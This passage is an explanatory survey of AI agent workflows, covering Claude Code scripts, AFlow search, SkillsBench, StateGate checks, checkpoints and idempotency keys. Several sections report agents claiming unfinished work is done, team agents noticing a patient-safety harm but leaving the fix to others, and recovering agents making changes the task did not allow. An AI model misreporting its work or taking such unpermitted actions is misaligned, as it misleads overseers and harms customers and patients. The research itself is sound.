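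The most detailed figures come from a project described in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. Jarred Sumner used workflows to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. Hundreds of subagents wrote the files, with two reviewers for each file, and a loop then worked through build and test failures. This produced about 750,000 lines in eleven days, and 99.8% of the existing tests passed. The new version wasn't yet in production at the time. Anthropic doesn't compare the project with the same job done without a workflow, so it shows that a very large run can succeed but not how much the workflow contributed.

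### Common patterns and their cost

The audit combines two of the patterns Anthropic recommends. Fan-out splits a job into many small ones, runs a subagent on each and merges the results. Adversarial verification gives each result to another subagent that tries to refute it.

In a tournament, several subagents attempt the same task in different ways, and a judge compares the results in pairs until one is left. Anthropic says that comparing two items is more reliable than scoring each one separately, but again gives no figures. It also suggests the method for ranking long lists, such as 1,000 support tickets. Picking a winner from 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons. Sorting the whole list takes up to about 9,000 with a standard merge sort, and each comparison would need its own subagent. Anthropic's alternative, which takes less compute, is to sort the items into rough groups first.

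The "loop until done" pattern suits jobs of unknown size. The script keeps starting subagents until a round produces no new findings. The loop can also stop when all the subagents overlook a remaining fault, so stopping doesn't show that the code is clean.

Anthropic says workflows can use "meaningfully more tokens" than working through the same task in conversation, but it doesn't give a ratio. If the shop's audit produces 20 findings, it starts 70 subagents, which would use 2.1 million tokens at an assumed 30,000 each. Claude Code normally shows a warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents or its projected total passes 1.5 million tokens, but the warning doesn't pause the run.

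Users can set a token budget in the prompt, give simple stages to a smaller model, or try the workflow on one directory first. Subagents with identical settings can reuse the cached opening of each other's prompts. To make this more likely, the runtime holds most of them back for up to five seconds until the first begins to respond. Anthropic advises against using workflows for routine work and says most coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers.

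GitHub released a similar feature for its Copilot agent as a public preview on October 1, 2026. *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (GitHub, 2026) describes a workflow as a program that the user or Copilot writes. With the `/fleet` command, by contrast, Copilot coordinates the subagents itself. One suggested workflow collects unresolved review comments, uses two models to check whether each still matters, and reports only those on which both agree.

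In *Dynamic Workflows*, Sizikov (2026) had Copilot convert an older customer support demo, whose steps existed only as text instructions to several agents, into a script. The script translates a message, classifies its sentiment, and uses a lookup table to choose which agent replies. If the classification returns nothing, the script treats the message as neutral and marks the result as "degraded". An angry customer would then get a reply from the agent meant for neutral enquiries. This default may be wrong, but anyone who reads the script can find and change it.

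### Graphs that import and graphs that work

A model that writes its own workflow can get the structure wrong before any step runs. Early tests of this skill, including WorFBench (2024), mostly examined an abstract plan without executing it. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead had models build workflows for Dify and Coze, two visual workflow platforms, and ran them on Dify. The benchmark has 27 tasks adapted from real workflows. In each task, the user adds, changes or removes requirements over two to four rounds. There are 79 instructions in total, each with three test cases.

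The model lists the nodes it wants, explains its design and writes the graph in a simplified format, which software converts into a file for the platform. To count towards the pass rate, this file must import, use the requested inputs and outputs, include the key nodes, and match the model's explanation. A file can pass even if the workflow doesn't run successfully. The resolve rate is the share of test cases in which the workflow ran and its output met the requirements, with GPT-5.1 judging any text.

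| Model | Pass rate | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.2% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3% | 48.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.2% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.5% | 47.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 62.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3% | 34.5% |

Assuming that workflows that fail the checks solve no test cases, Gemini's passing workflows solved about three-quarters of theirs. The gap between passing checks and solving cases was sometimes much wider. On software development tasks, for example, GLM-4.6 passed 45.8% of the checks but solved 5.6% of the cases.

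Some errors were structural. Kimi K2's workflow couldn't run because it had an edge from a loop node to the start of the loop's own contents, which the platform forbids. Other failures came from the benchmark's bookkeeping rules. GLM-4.6 used two nodes that it had left off its initial list, which wouldn't by itself stop a workflow from running. Most models also did worse in later rounds, because each new request had to fit the existing workflow.

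Zhong and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 better instructions, a summary of earlier variables, up to five attempts, and automatic repairs for the four most common errors. Together these changes raised the resolve rate by 4.8 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 points for GPT-5.2, but repairing a graph's format helps only a little when the workflow is wrong for the task.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher. The test also requires an unfamiliar graph format. Claude Code and Copilot let the model write JavaScript instead, so the error rates may not apply to those scripts.

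### Searching for a better graph

Instead of trusting one draft, a program can generate many graphs, test each one and keep the best. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, do this with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of options and spends more effort on the promising branches. Each point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow in code. The search needs a set of problems with known answers and a function that scores a workflow's output. It runs as follows:

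1. Set aside 20% of the problems for the search and keep the other 80% for the final test. Run a blank template, a single model call without a prompt, five times on the first group, and keep the problems whose scores vary most.
2. Choose a workflow to improve from among the best so far and the blank template.
3. Show an "optimizer" model the chosen workflow, the earlier changes to it with their effects, and logs of its wrong answers. The optimizer makes one change, such as rewording a prompt or adding a step that votes among several answers.
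4. Run the new workflow five times on the search problems and compute its average score.
5. Record whether the change helped, so that the optimizer sees this the next time it works on the same parent.
6. Repeat from step 2, up to 20 times in the experiments, or stop sooner if the best scores no longer improve.

The choice in step 2 is partly random. With n candidates, the probability of choosing workflow i is

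P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where sᵢ is the workflow's score, s_max is the best score, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. If three candidates score 93, 91 and 88 out of 100, their probabilities are about 57%, 29% and 14%. The first term guarantees every candidate some chance, which helps the search leave a branch that has stopped improving.

On grade-school maths problems, each successful round of the search added a step or reworded a prompt. In round 5, one of the failures, the optimizer added a reviewer that changed answers without working through the problem again, and accuracy fell. In round 14, another failure, it had the model rephrase each question, but the new wording put too much emphasis on discounts.

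With GPT-4o mini running the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3% over six benchmarks of maths, coding and question answering, compared with 72.8% for a single call and 76.0% for the best method designed by hand. It beat the manual methods by almost ten points on one coding benchmark but by less than one on grade-school maths, where the model already scored above 92%. Both models in this test are now far out of date, so the gain is a poor guide to what a search would add today.

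A workflow graph that suits one model may not suit another. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, GPT-4o mini scored 94.7% with the workflow found for it and 90.8% with the one found for DeepSeek-V2.5. The lower score was slightly below the 91.6% from a simple vote among several answers. The test has only about 130 problems, so these gaps amount to about five problems at most. Still, a team that switches models should test its workflow again.

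Searching also costs money. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) puts the cost of one AFlow search, limited to 20 rounds, at about $44. Later methods try to search more efficiently. *HierFlow* (2026) splits a task into subtasks and runs a small search for each, and *FlowScout* (2026) uses records of earlier tasks to guide the search.

The scoring function is a bigger problem for procedures. Suppose the shop ran AFlow on 500 old refund requests and scored only the final decision. The supervisor nearly always agrees with the policy judgement, so removing the approval step would barely change the score, and the search could drop it. The shop would have to score the steps taken as well as the final decision, or put the approval in code that the optimizer can't edit.

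### Saving a run and using it again

In Claude Code, a user whose run went well can save its script as a command by selecting the run, pressing "s" and entering a name. A command saved in the project's folder is available to everyone with a copy of the project, while one saved in the user's home folder is available only to that user, in every project. If both folders contain a command with the same name, the project's version runs.

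A reusable script needs its inputs separated from its logic. The audit above reads the file list from `args`, so the shop can run `/audit-refunds` on other files next month without editing the script. A script with the 50 paths written into it would silently keep checking the old files.

Users can also put a workflow inside a skill, a folder of instructions that an agent can look up when it needs them. The agent reads the skill's short description to decide whether the skill fits the task. Anthropic suggests telling Claude to treat a workflow stored this way as a template it may adapt. That makes the procedure more flexible, but the steps may then differ from those in the run that someone approved of.

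#### Extracting a workflow from a trace

A model can also do the task first, choosing its steps freely, and write the workflow afterwards. In *FlowMind*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that doing both at once overloads the model. They let it finish the task with ordinary tools, then replace those with tools for building a graph from the trace. They test the resulting workflows by running them on new inputs.

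| Share of 141 cases passed | Graph built during a reason-and-act run | Graph built after it | Graph built during a planned run | Graph built after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 18.4% | 17.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.3% | 21.3% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3% | 26.2% | 24.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 23.4% | 32.6% | 35.5% |

Separating the two jobs usually helped, but not always, and even the best result was low. Much of the benefit for small models seems to come from getting them to build the graph, rather than from reducing overload. Of 200 failed cases that Liu and colleagues examined, 133 were largely correct runs in which the model never built a graph. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the pass rate was 4.3% for the ordinary reason-and-act run, 15.1% with a reminder to build the graph, and 20.4% with the two stages fully separate. The reminder accounts for about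 two-thirds of the gain.

A finished run and a valid graph also don't guarantee a working procedure. In GPT-5's best setup, every run finished and 81% of the graphs were valid, but only 35.5% of the cases passed.

*GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026), a system at Microsoft, instead starts from records of how engineers resolved past database incidents. From these it extracts a graph of problems and actions, with edges for "causes", "resolves" and "leads to". It merges similar nodes, so thousands of incidents can share one graph. During a new incident, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and a model chooses the next action from it.

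The graph also changes with use. After each investigation, the system computes a quality score between 0 and 1 from a model's rating of usefulness, the support in the evidence, and user feedback. If the score is at least 0.8, the system divides it by the length of the path and adds the result to the weight of every node and edge on that path. A six-step investigation that scores 0.9 adds 0.15 to each weight. Heavier edges are more likely to turn up in later searches. All weights shrink by a fixed share at regular intervals, so paths no longer in use gradually become less likely to turn up.

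Experts marked up 30 incident tickets to check the extraction. The system found 90% of the nodes, and 96% of the nodes it produced were correct. The largest group of errors (38%) involved actions that the engineers had implied but not written down. Such omissions also make written procedures hard to convert. In tests on 93 other incidents, GraphMind did better than a system that retrieved summaries of old cases, and the changing weights cut the rate of hallucinations by 26%. However, a model supplies part of the quality score, so the path that led to a convincing but wrong diagnosis could be strengthened when no user corrects it.

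| Stored form | Where it comes from | Who chooses the next step on reuse | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved script | A run that a person wanted to keep | Code | Repeats a wrong assumption exactly |
| Written skill | A person or a model | The model, after reading the skill | The agent may not find it, or may follow it where it doesn't fit |
| FlowMind workflow | The trace of a model's run | The stored graph | The summary may not reproduce the run |
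| GraphMind graph | Records of human work, then the system's own runs | The model, guided by weights | Omits steps that nobody wrote down |

### Skills that models write for themselves

The best controlled evidence on self-written procedures comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests skills on 87 tasks in eight fields. Each task has skills that people selected and a program that checks the answer. These skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a model and an agent program.

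For three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills. One session read the task and wrote instructions, but was not allowed to solve it directly. A fresh session then tried to solve the task with those instructions.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
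| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Bad advice only partly explains why agents scored lower with self-written skills than with none. Li and colleagues read a small sample of traces with extreme results. In 10 of the 12 they checked from Codex and Gemini, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. An unread skill should not change the score, so this can't explain the drop of more than 11 points, most of which remains unexplained. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one trial, and writing the skill sometimes used up the effort needed for the task.

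The size of the effect is uncertain too. *SoK* (2026) cites an average loss of only 1.3 points on the same benchmark, and *Skill∞* (2026) reports 42.9% with self-written skills against 45.5% without any. The benchmark's tasks have also changed between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) uses 87 tasks, of which only 79 appear in an earlier set of 86, and some of those have new instructions or files. Writing a skill in one go didn't help in any of the three results.

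They also don't test the most common reason for saving a procedure, which is that it worked. The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before anyone had solved the task. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that these agents wrote each skill for a task they had already seen and used it immediately, rather than building a library for future tasks.

*Skill∞* suggests, however, that models can write useful procedures when their drafts are tested and revised. Its method starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically, and it reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for the human-curated skills in the same experiment.

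Good procedures can also lower performance when they don't suit the task. Curated skills reduced the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would do. Short and medium-length skills added about 19 to 21 points, while the most exhaustive ones added less than one. As a library grows, the right skill also becomes harder to find. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance fell substantially when agents had to choose for themselves which skills to load from a set that included irrelevant ones.

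### How a saved procedure repeats an error

One SkillsBench task asks for the mass of an object in a 3D scan. The self-written skill stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted the units. In two later attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning this assumption, which made both answers wrong by a factor of 1,000 although every other step was correct. The curated skill included a warning against the assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task was partly ambiguous.

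A script can also contain an error that its first run doesn't reveal. Suppose the shop's script for the 300 grinders counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. All the grinders were ordered last week, so they are within the 30 days by either date, and every refund is correct. The supervisor saves the script as `/batch-refunds`. Three months later, a shipment of kettles arrives five weeks late, some of them broken. The script rejects every refund request, including those from customers who complained the day after delivery.

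Running the script again wouldn't reveal the mistake. On those requests the shop would measure perfect consistency and a pass^k of zero. An agent that read the policy again for each customer might get some kettles wrong and others right, and the inconsistency could alert someone.

Before saving the script, the shop needs to try a case where the two dates lead to different decisions, such as an order from 40 days ago that arrived yesterday. A skill can also be too specific to reuse. In SkillsBench, the clearest success for a self-written skill came on a task about fixing a web page, where the skill named the faulty components and listed every element that the checking program would inspect. It solved that task perfectly but would be of little use on any other page.

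## Checking steps, retrying failures and resuming interrupted runs

A script that counts from the right date can still go wrong while it runs. A subagent may skip half of its file, the payment service may time out, or the computer may crash after 200 of 300 refunds. After each node, the runtime has to determine whether the step is done and what to do if it isn't. After a crash, it also has to determine which steps to repeat.

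### Evidence that a step is done

The shop's runtime could look for four kinds of evidence that the refund node has paid $240 for the grinder.

| Evidence | For the refund node | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own report | "The refund has gone through" | The model never called the payment tool |
| A format check | The refund number has the form R-118 | The model made up a number in that form |
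| A test of the result | The payment service lists R-118 for $240 | The customer had no right to a refund |
| A second model's review | Another model reads the trace and agrees | Both models misread the policy |

The model's own report is the weakest evidence that a step succeeded. As the SOP-Bench results showed, a model can mark nearly every task in a procedure as complete and still get most of them wrong. A reviewing model also makes mistakes, and its false alarms can cancel much of the benefit of a retry.

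*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a permitted transition in a workflow graph doesn't show that the agent did the work. A graph can require an agent to read the files before it writes the report, but an agent that has read only one file can say it has finished and move on.

Their runtime keeps two records of progress. The agent writes its claims to one, and only the runtime can write to the other. After each stage, a program inspects the files on disk instead of relying on the claims. It can check the value of a field, count files, confirm that the run is in a permitted stage, or look for tool calls outside an approved list. If something is missing, the runtime repeats the stage with a list of the missing items in the prompt. After a set number of attempts, it stops and reports a failure.

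Huang and colleagues move a rule from the prompt into such a check only if a program can decide it, the evidence is in a file, the rule applies at the boundary between stages, and the check captures the rule's full meaning. "Analyse every file" meets these conditions, but "use good judgement about severity" has to stay in the prompt. They also deliberately damage sample files to find checks that never fail.

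One study compared four ways of running a security audit in which the agent had to decompile Java files and find a hidden flaw in a login system.

| | One long prompt | Graph | Graph with checks that trust the agent's report | StateGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files made readable | 6 | 0 | 25,232 | 178 |
| Files analysed | 6 | 0 | 19 | 178 |
| Time in minutes | 34.7 | 55.1 | 79.8 | 66.5 |
| Flaw found | No | No | No | Yes |

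In the third arrangement, the agent produced 25,232 files but analysed only 19. It is less clear from a single task how much StateGate helps in general. Its agent analysed 100% of the files it had made readable, but so did the agent with one long prompt, which had made only six files readable. A coverage figure is of little use unless the list of what needs checking comes from a source other than the agent.

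Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that compliance with such checks doesn't depend on context length. It gives a compliance rate of (1 − δ)^m, where δ is the chance that a single check gives a wrong verdict and m is the number of checks, so the rate is 82% with 20 checks and a δ of 1%. The formula leaves out runs that stop because the agent never produces the files. An agent can also misunderstand the code even if it opens all 178 files and passes every check.

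### Voting on very small steps

When no program can check an answer, the runtime can send the model the same question several times and compare the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

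Each model call made one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned its move and the resulting position. The runtime repeated the call until one answer had k more votes than any other. With k = 3, three identical answers settle a move, but if one of the first three differs, the leading answer needs at least four votes.

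If a single answer is right with probability p and all errors produce the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

p_step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

and a run of s steps succeeds with probability p_step^s. At 99% per answer, a margin of three gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and a margin of four gives 99%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

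Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got roughly one in a thousand short answers wrong. At that rate, it would have had practically no chance of getting through a million moves without voting. Voting with k = 3 let it complete them all without an error, using more than three million calls.

Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, so the runtime was designed to remove answers whose reasoning was confused from the start. It discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, instead of repairing it. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong. Discarding misformatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

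One move still took 18 votes. Several samples treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one and produced the same illegal move. But they recorded the resulting position in two different ways, and the runtime counted votes together only if both the move and the position matched. Votes for the illegal move were therefore split between two candidates, which probably helped the right answer win.

The result depends on the steps being small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and by the paper's formula the expected cost would rise by a factor of about 23,000. The task was also unusually convenient, since every move had one right answer, the prompt gave the strategy, and the team could measure the error rate in advance because it knew the solution.

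The shop's policy judgement has none of these advantages. If the model gets the rule on cracked hoppers wrong in 60% of samples, a vote with k = 3 lowers the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 23%. Voting also has to come before any action. The runtime can sample three answers on whether to pay a refund, but it should call the payment tool only once.

### When every part passes and nobody tests the whole

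Steps that each pass their checks can still combine into something harmful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked that it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs one agent did everything, while in others a manager split the work among eight coders who all used the same model.

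The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and between 1 and 5 with the two other Claude models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the gaps were between 3 and 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be small on another.

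The transcripts suggest that this is because agents in teams less often ran the finished program on the synthetic patient records they had received, so they less often saw how many sepsis cases it missed. An agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of team runs on the sepsis task. Those that noticed were also less likely to fix it, and some said the repair was somebody else's job.

Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing problems and attempting fixes, its lead was only 4 points. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't assign these behaviours at random, so the result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of a 12-point lead, and that share wasn't statistically significant.

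Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. The team tried dedicated reviewers, peer review among coders, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file.

Similarly, each subagent in a fan-out sees only its own file. The study didn't test workflow graphs, but its results suggest adding a final node that runs the combined product on representative cases, with an edge back to a repair step.

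### Four responses to a failed step

When a check fails or a tool returns an error, the runtime can respond in four ways.

| Response | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Call the payment service again after a timeout | The first call may have worked |
| Substitute | Use another model or a default value | The default may be wrong, as when an angry customer counts as neutral |
| Stop | Hand the request to the supervisor | One bad request may hold up 299 good ones |
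| Continue without the result | Leave the file out of the audit | The report may look complete |

Continuing after a failure is often reasonable in a large fan-out, but the script can easily overstate its coverage. If the shop's payment audit lost the results for three of its 50 files and divided files reviewed by results received, it would get 47 out of 47 and report 100% coverage. The script has to divide by the number of files in the original list.

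Sometimes a workflow stops or continues after a failure without anyone having chosen that behavior. In Claude Code, the script continues with a null result if a subagent fails inside `parallel()` or `pipeline()`, but the run ends if the script was waiting for that subagent directly. A small difference in how the model wrote the script can therefore determine whether the user sees an error or a shorter report.

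#### What workflow authors build

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a visual automation platform. About 30% used at least one of its error-handling features. Only 11% had such a feature that the researchers could trace back to a model's output without first reaching a tool or another error handler.

| Feature | Times used |
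|---|---|
| Continue after an error, or send it down a separate path | 2,608 |
| Retry the node | 1,854 |
| Always pass on some output, even if there is none | 1,575 |
| Stop the run with an error | 111 |
| Start a separate workflow when an error occurs | 100 |
| Pass on an error from a nested workflow | 31 |

Workflow authors chose settings that keep a run going far more often than ones that stop it or start a recovery workflow. These settings don't always hide failures, because the most common one includes sending the error to a fallback branch. The counts also leave out ordinary branches that test a model's answer. Many public templates are demonstrations, and private workflows may be more careful. The files also don't show whether what the authors built works.

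This kind of error handling reacts when a node crashes, so it doesn't catch a model that misreads a $240 invoice as $420. One template that Tang and colleagues describe goes further than most by repairing the model's output, looking for duplicate invoices, comparing the result with a database, and sending doubtful cases to a person. But none of its automatic checks compares the amount with the original invoice.

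### Checkpoints and replay

A checkpoint is saved state from which an interrupted run can continue. If the refund graph saves a checkpoint after every node and the computer crashes during the policy judgement, the runtime can load the last checkpoint and repeat only the model call for that judgement.

A crash in the refund node is more serious. The computer may fail after the payment service pays the $240 but before the runtime saves the refund number. The last checkpoint then shows the refund as approved but unpaid, so a resumed run pays it again.

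Workflow frameworks offer different guarantees about whether a resumed run repeats completed work. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) compared the frameworks' documentation with their behaviour, using test programs that made no model calls. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run doesn't repeat completed work, but version 1.15.2 did. The LlamaIndex Workflows documentation warns that code placed before a pause may run again. LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat completed work after a planned pause, but did after the operating system killed the process. Moving a refund workflow between frameworks could therefore cause duplicate payments, even if its steps stay the same.

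The same test showed that if a LangGraph run is waiting for a supervisor's answer and several processes running the same program receive it at once, each can continue the run and pay the refund. Every process did so in 36 of 40 test configurations. Khan's fix makes each process claim the answer in a shared database before any node runs, so that one continues and the others have to stop.

Claude Code resumes an interrupted run by replaying the script from the top instead of loading a single snapshot. Whenever the script starts a subagent that has already finished, Claude Code returns the saved result. This works only if the script makes the same calls in the same order. If the script put the current time in its first prompt, that prompt would change on the second run, and that subagent and every later one would have to start over. Using a random number to decide which files to inspect would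 cause the same problem. Claude Code therefore raises an error if a script reads the clock or generates a random number. A script that needs the date can receive it as an input, which stays the same on a relaunch.

#### Why a finished step runs again

Suppose a script starts subagents A, B, C and D in that order, one for each of four refund requests. B fails, the other three finish, and a user asks Claude to relaunch the script.

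| Subagent | First run | Relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished, paid $60 | Returns the saved result |
| B | Failed | Runs again |
| C | Finished, paid $90 | Runs again and may pay another $90 |
| D | Finished, refused the refund | Runs again |

Under Anthropic's rule, a failed subagent runs again, and so does every subagent that the script started after it. Suppose a script starts subagents A, B, C and D in that order, and B fails but C finishes. In an audit, rerunning C only wastes tokens. If C issues refunds, however, it may pay the customer a second time, because discarding its saved result doesn't reverse its payment. Editing the script to start A, C, B and D doesn't remove this risk, because C is now where B used to be and only A's result is kept.

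Automatic restarts carry a similar risk. If a subagent stops producing output for long enough, Claude Code restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. The new attempt starts without the old transcript, but any files the old attempt changed stay changed. If an attempt paid a refund and then stalled, the next one would start with a prompt that doesn't mention the payment.

### Preventing a second payment

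The obvious precaution before retrying a payment is to check whether the first attempt went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well such checks work for agents in 25,930 runs with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The agents had instructions to perform every action exactly once, and the simulator injected faults such as timeouts.

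After a timeout, the request may have failed, it may have succeeded but the reply was lost, or it may still be in transit. When the reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, checked the records first and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they found no record of it and sent it again before the first request arrived.

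Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. A missing request may have vanished, or it may be delayed and arrive later. Until it arrives, every check returns the same answer in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request has vanished must eventually send it again. It will therefore also resend a request that is only delayed, and the original can still arrive afterwards.

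Waiting before checking works if the delay is short and predictable. When all late requests arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. Client software that retried automatically, without reporting the retries to the model, lowered the share of runs in which each action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

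A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request, such as "refund-4471-item-1". If the payment service receives the same key twice, it returns the result of the first request instead of paying again. When every service in Li's simulation accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs, because agents nearly always used them. The remaining duplicates came from first requests without a key and retries with a new key.

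Relaunching C with such a key would return the original refund's number. If C decided on $80 the second time, a service with strict rules would reject the request because the key already belongs to a $90 refund. A person could then find out which amount is right.

#### Who should choose the key

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied naturally occurring failures in recorded runs, mostly from older models in a simulated shopping app. The agents wrote blocks of code, some of which failed after taking partial effect. The agents then rewrote the code and continued. In an estimated 24.6% of these recoveries (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%), they left behind a change that the task didn't allow.

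Two-thirds of the 30 harmful recoveries in the sample repeated an earlier action, such as adding a product twice. In a 17-case pilot, letting the model choose the keys brought no detectable improvement, because the model gave the repeated action a new key. This seems to conflict with Li's results, but the pilot used a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, that was rewriting whole blocks of code, whereas Li's agents mostly had to repeat a single call.

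It is safer for the runtime to create the key, but the key has to distinguish a repeated action from a new one. Trofimov and Novikov examined keys built from the content of each call. These would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, but in 30 cases they would also have matched actions that the task required. If a customer returns two identical kettles from one order, a key made from the order number and amount would be the same for both refunds and would block the second. A key made from the order number and the individual item avoids this. It also stays the same on a relaunch, unlike a key that contains the time or run number.

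Keys do nothing about the other third of the harmful recoveries, in which agents emptied a customer's existing cart or ordered the wrong product.

If a duplicate gets through, the workflow can take a compensating action, which offsets an earlier one. For the shop, this means charging the customer $90 to recover the second refund. The runtime must first determine exactly which actions took effect, or the correction could do further damage. The customer also sees both transactions, so Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later. A sent email can't be reversed, so the shop should email the customer only after the payment service has confirmed the refund.

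## Finding design errors before a workflow runs

Retries and idempotency keys help when a step fails. A workflow can also go wrong when every step works but the steps are connected badly. Chen and colleagues call such errors workflow bugs, and their analyzer, APSIS, looks for them before the workflow runs.

The study examined 861 problem reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classed 783 of them as workflow bugs. Each bug had to come from the workflow's own logic and produce a feature in the graph that was absent from the repaired version. Problems with configuration, the computing environment or model quality didn't count. A check of the graph could therefore find all 783 errors in principle. Their share of the reports isn't an estimate of how often bad design causes agents to fail.

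### Six ways to break the refund graph

Chen and colleagues derived six categories of bug from a sample of 31 reports. Here is one error of each kind, planted in the refund graph.

| Category | Planted error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled or endless runs | The refund node waits for results from both the amount check and the supervisor | Refunds above $200 go through, but smaller ones wait forever because nobody asks the supervisor |
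| Broken data handoffs | The order lookup returns the price as the text "$240", but the amount check needs a number | The amount check crashes or makes a wrong comparison |
| Wrong routing | The amount check sends expensive refunds to "ask_supervisor", but the node is called "ask_person" | Refunds above $200 crash |
| Corrupted shared state | Two model calls judge the damage and the delivery date at the same time, and both write to "eligible" | If the date call writes "no" and the damage call then writes "yes", the shop pays a claim that came too late |
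| Unconnected sub-workflows | The policy judgement becomes a nested workflow that needs the order record, but the outer graph never passes it on | The nested workflow never starts, or judges without the record |
| Role or interrupt violations | The pause for approval comes first, before any node has read the request | The supervisor has to approve an empty form |

Some of these errors affect only certain requests. A developer who tests the misnamed node with a $60 kettle will see a perfect run.

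About a quarter of the 783 bugs, like the misnamed node, are visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depend on how a step or a field behaves. For example, a diagram of the two eligibility calls would show two nodes writing to one field, which is harmless if the field has a reducer that requires both answers to be "yes". About half of the bugs in Haystack, an open-source framework, are visible in the graph's shape, compared with 16% in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

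### The loop behind a $47,000 bill

The main example in the APSIS study is a research workflow in LangGraph with three nodes. "Research" leads to "analyze", "analyze" leads to "verify", and "verify" always leads back to "analyze". Each node works, and LangGraph accepts the graph without an error. A reachability check finds the problem in three steps:

1. For each node, list every node that a run could get to from it. From "analyze", a run can get to "verify" and then to "analyze" again.
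2. Group the nodes that can reach each other. "Analyze" and "verify" form such a group, which graph theory calls a strongly connected component.
3. Look for an edge that leaves the group. Neither node has one, so a run that enters the group can't finish.

Adding a conditional edge from "verify" to the end fixes the error. Without it, current versions of LangGraph would stop the run only at their default cap of 10,007 rounds. By then the run would have made about 10,000 model calls, costing $500 at an assumed five cents each, without producing a result.

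An exit edge doesn't guarantee that a run will take it. If "verify" is a model call that keeps returning the work for revision, the run continues even though the end is reachable. Only a working limit in code rules this out. In real projects, APSIS found one loop that could end only if a model set a flag, and another with a step limit that the run could never reach.

The incident behind the example was more complicated. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, which Chen and colleagues cite, describes four agents that could message each other. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days. A model chose to send each message through a tool call, so the loop did not follow fixed edges. A reachability check would have found it only if the analyzer had treated every possible message as an edge and had not accepted a model's decision to stop as a reliable exit.

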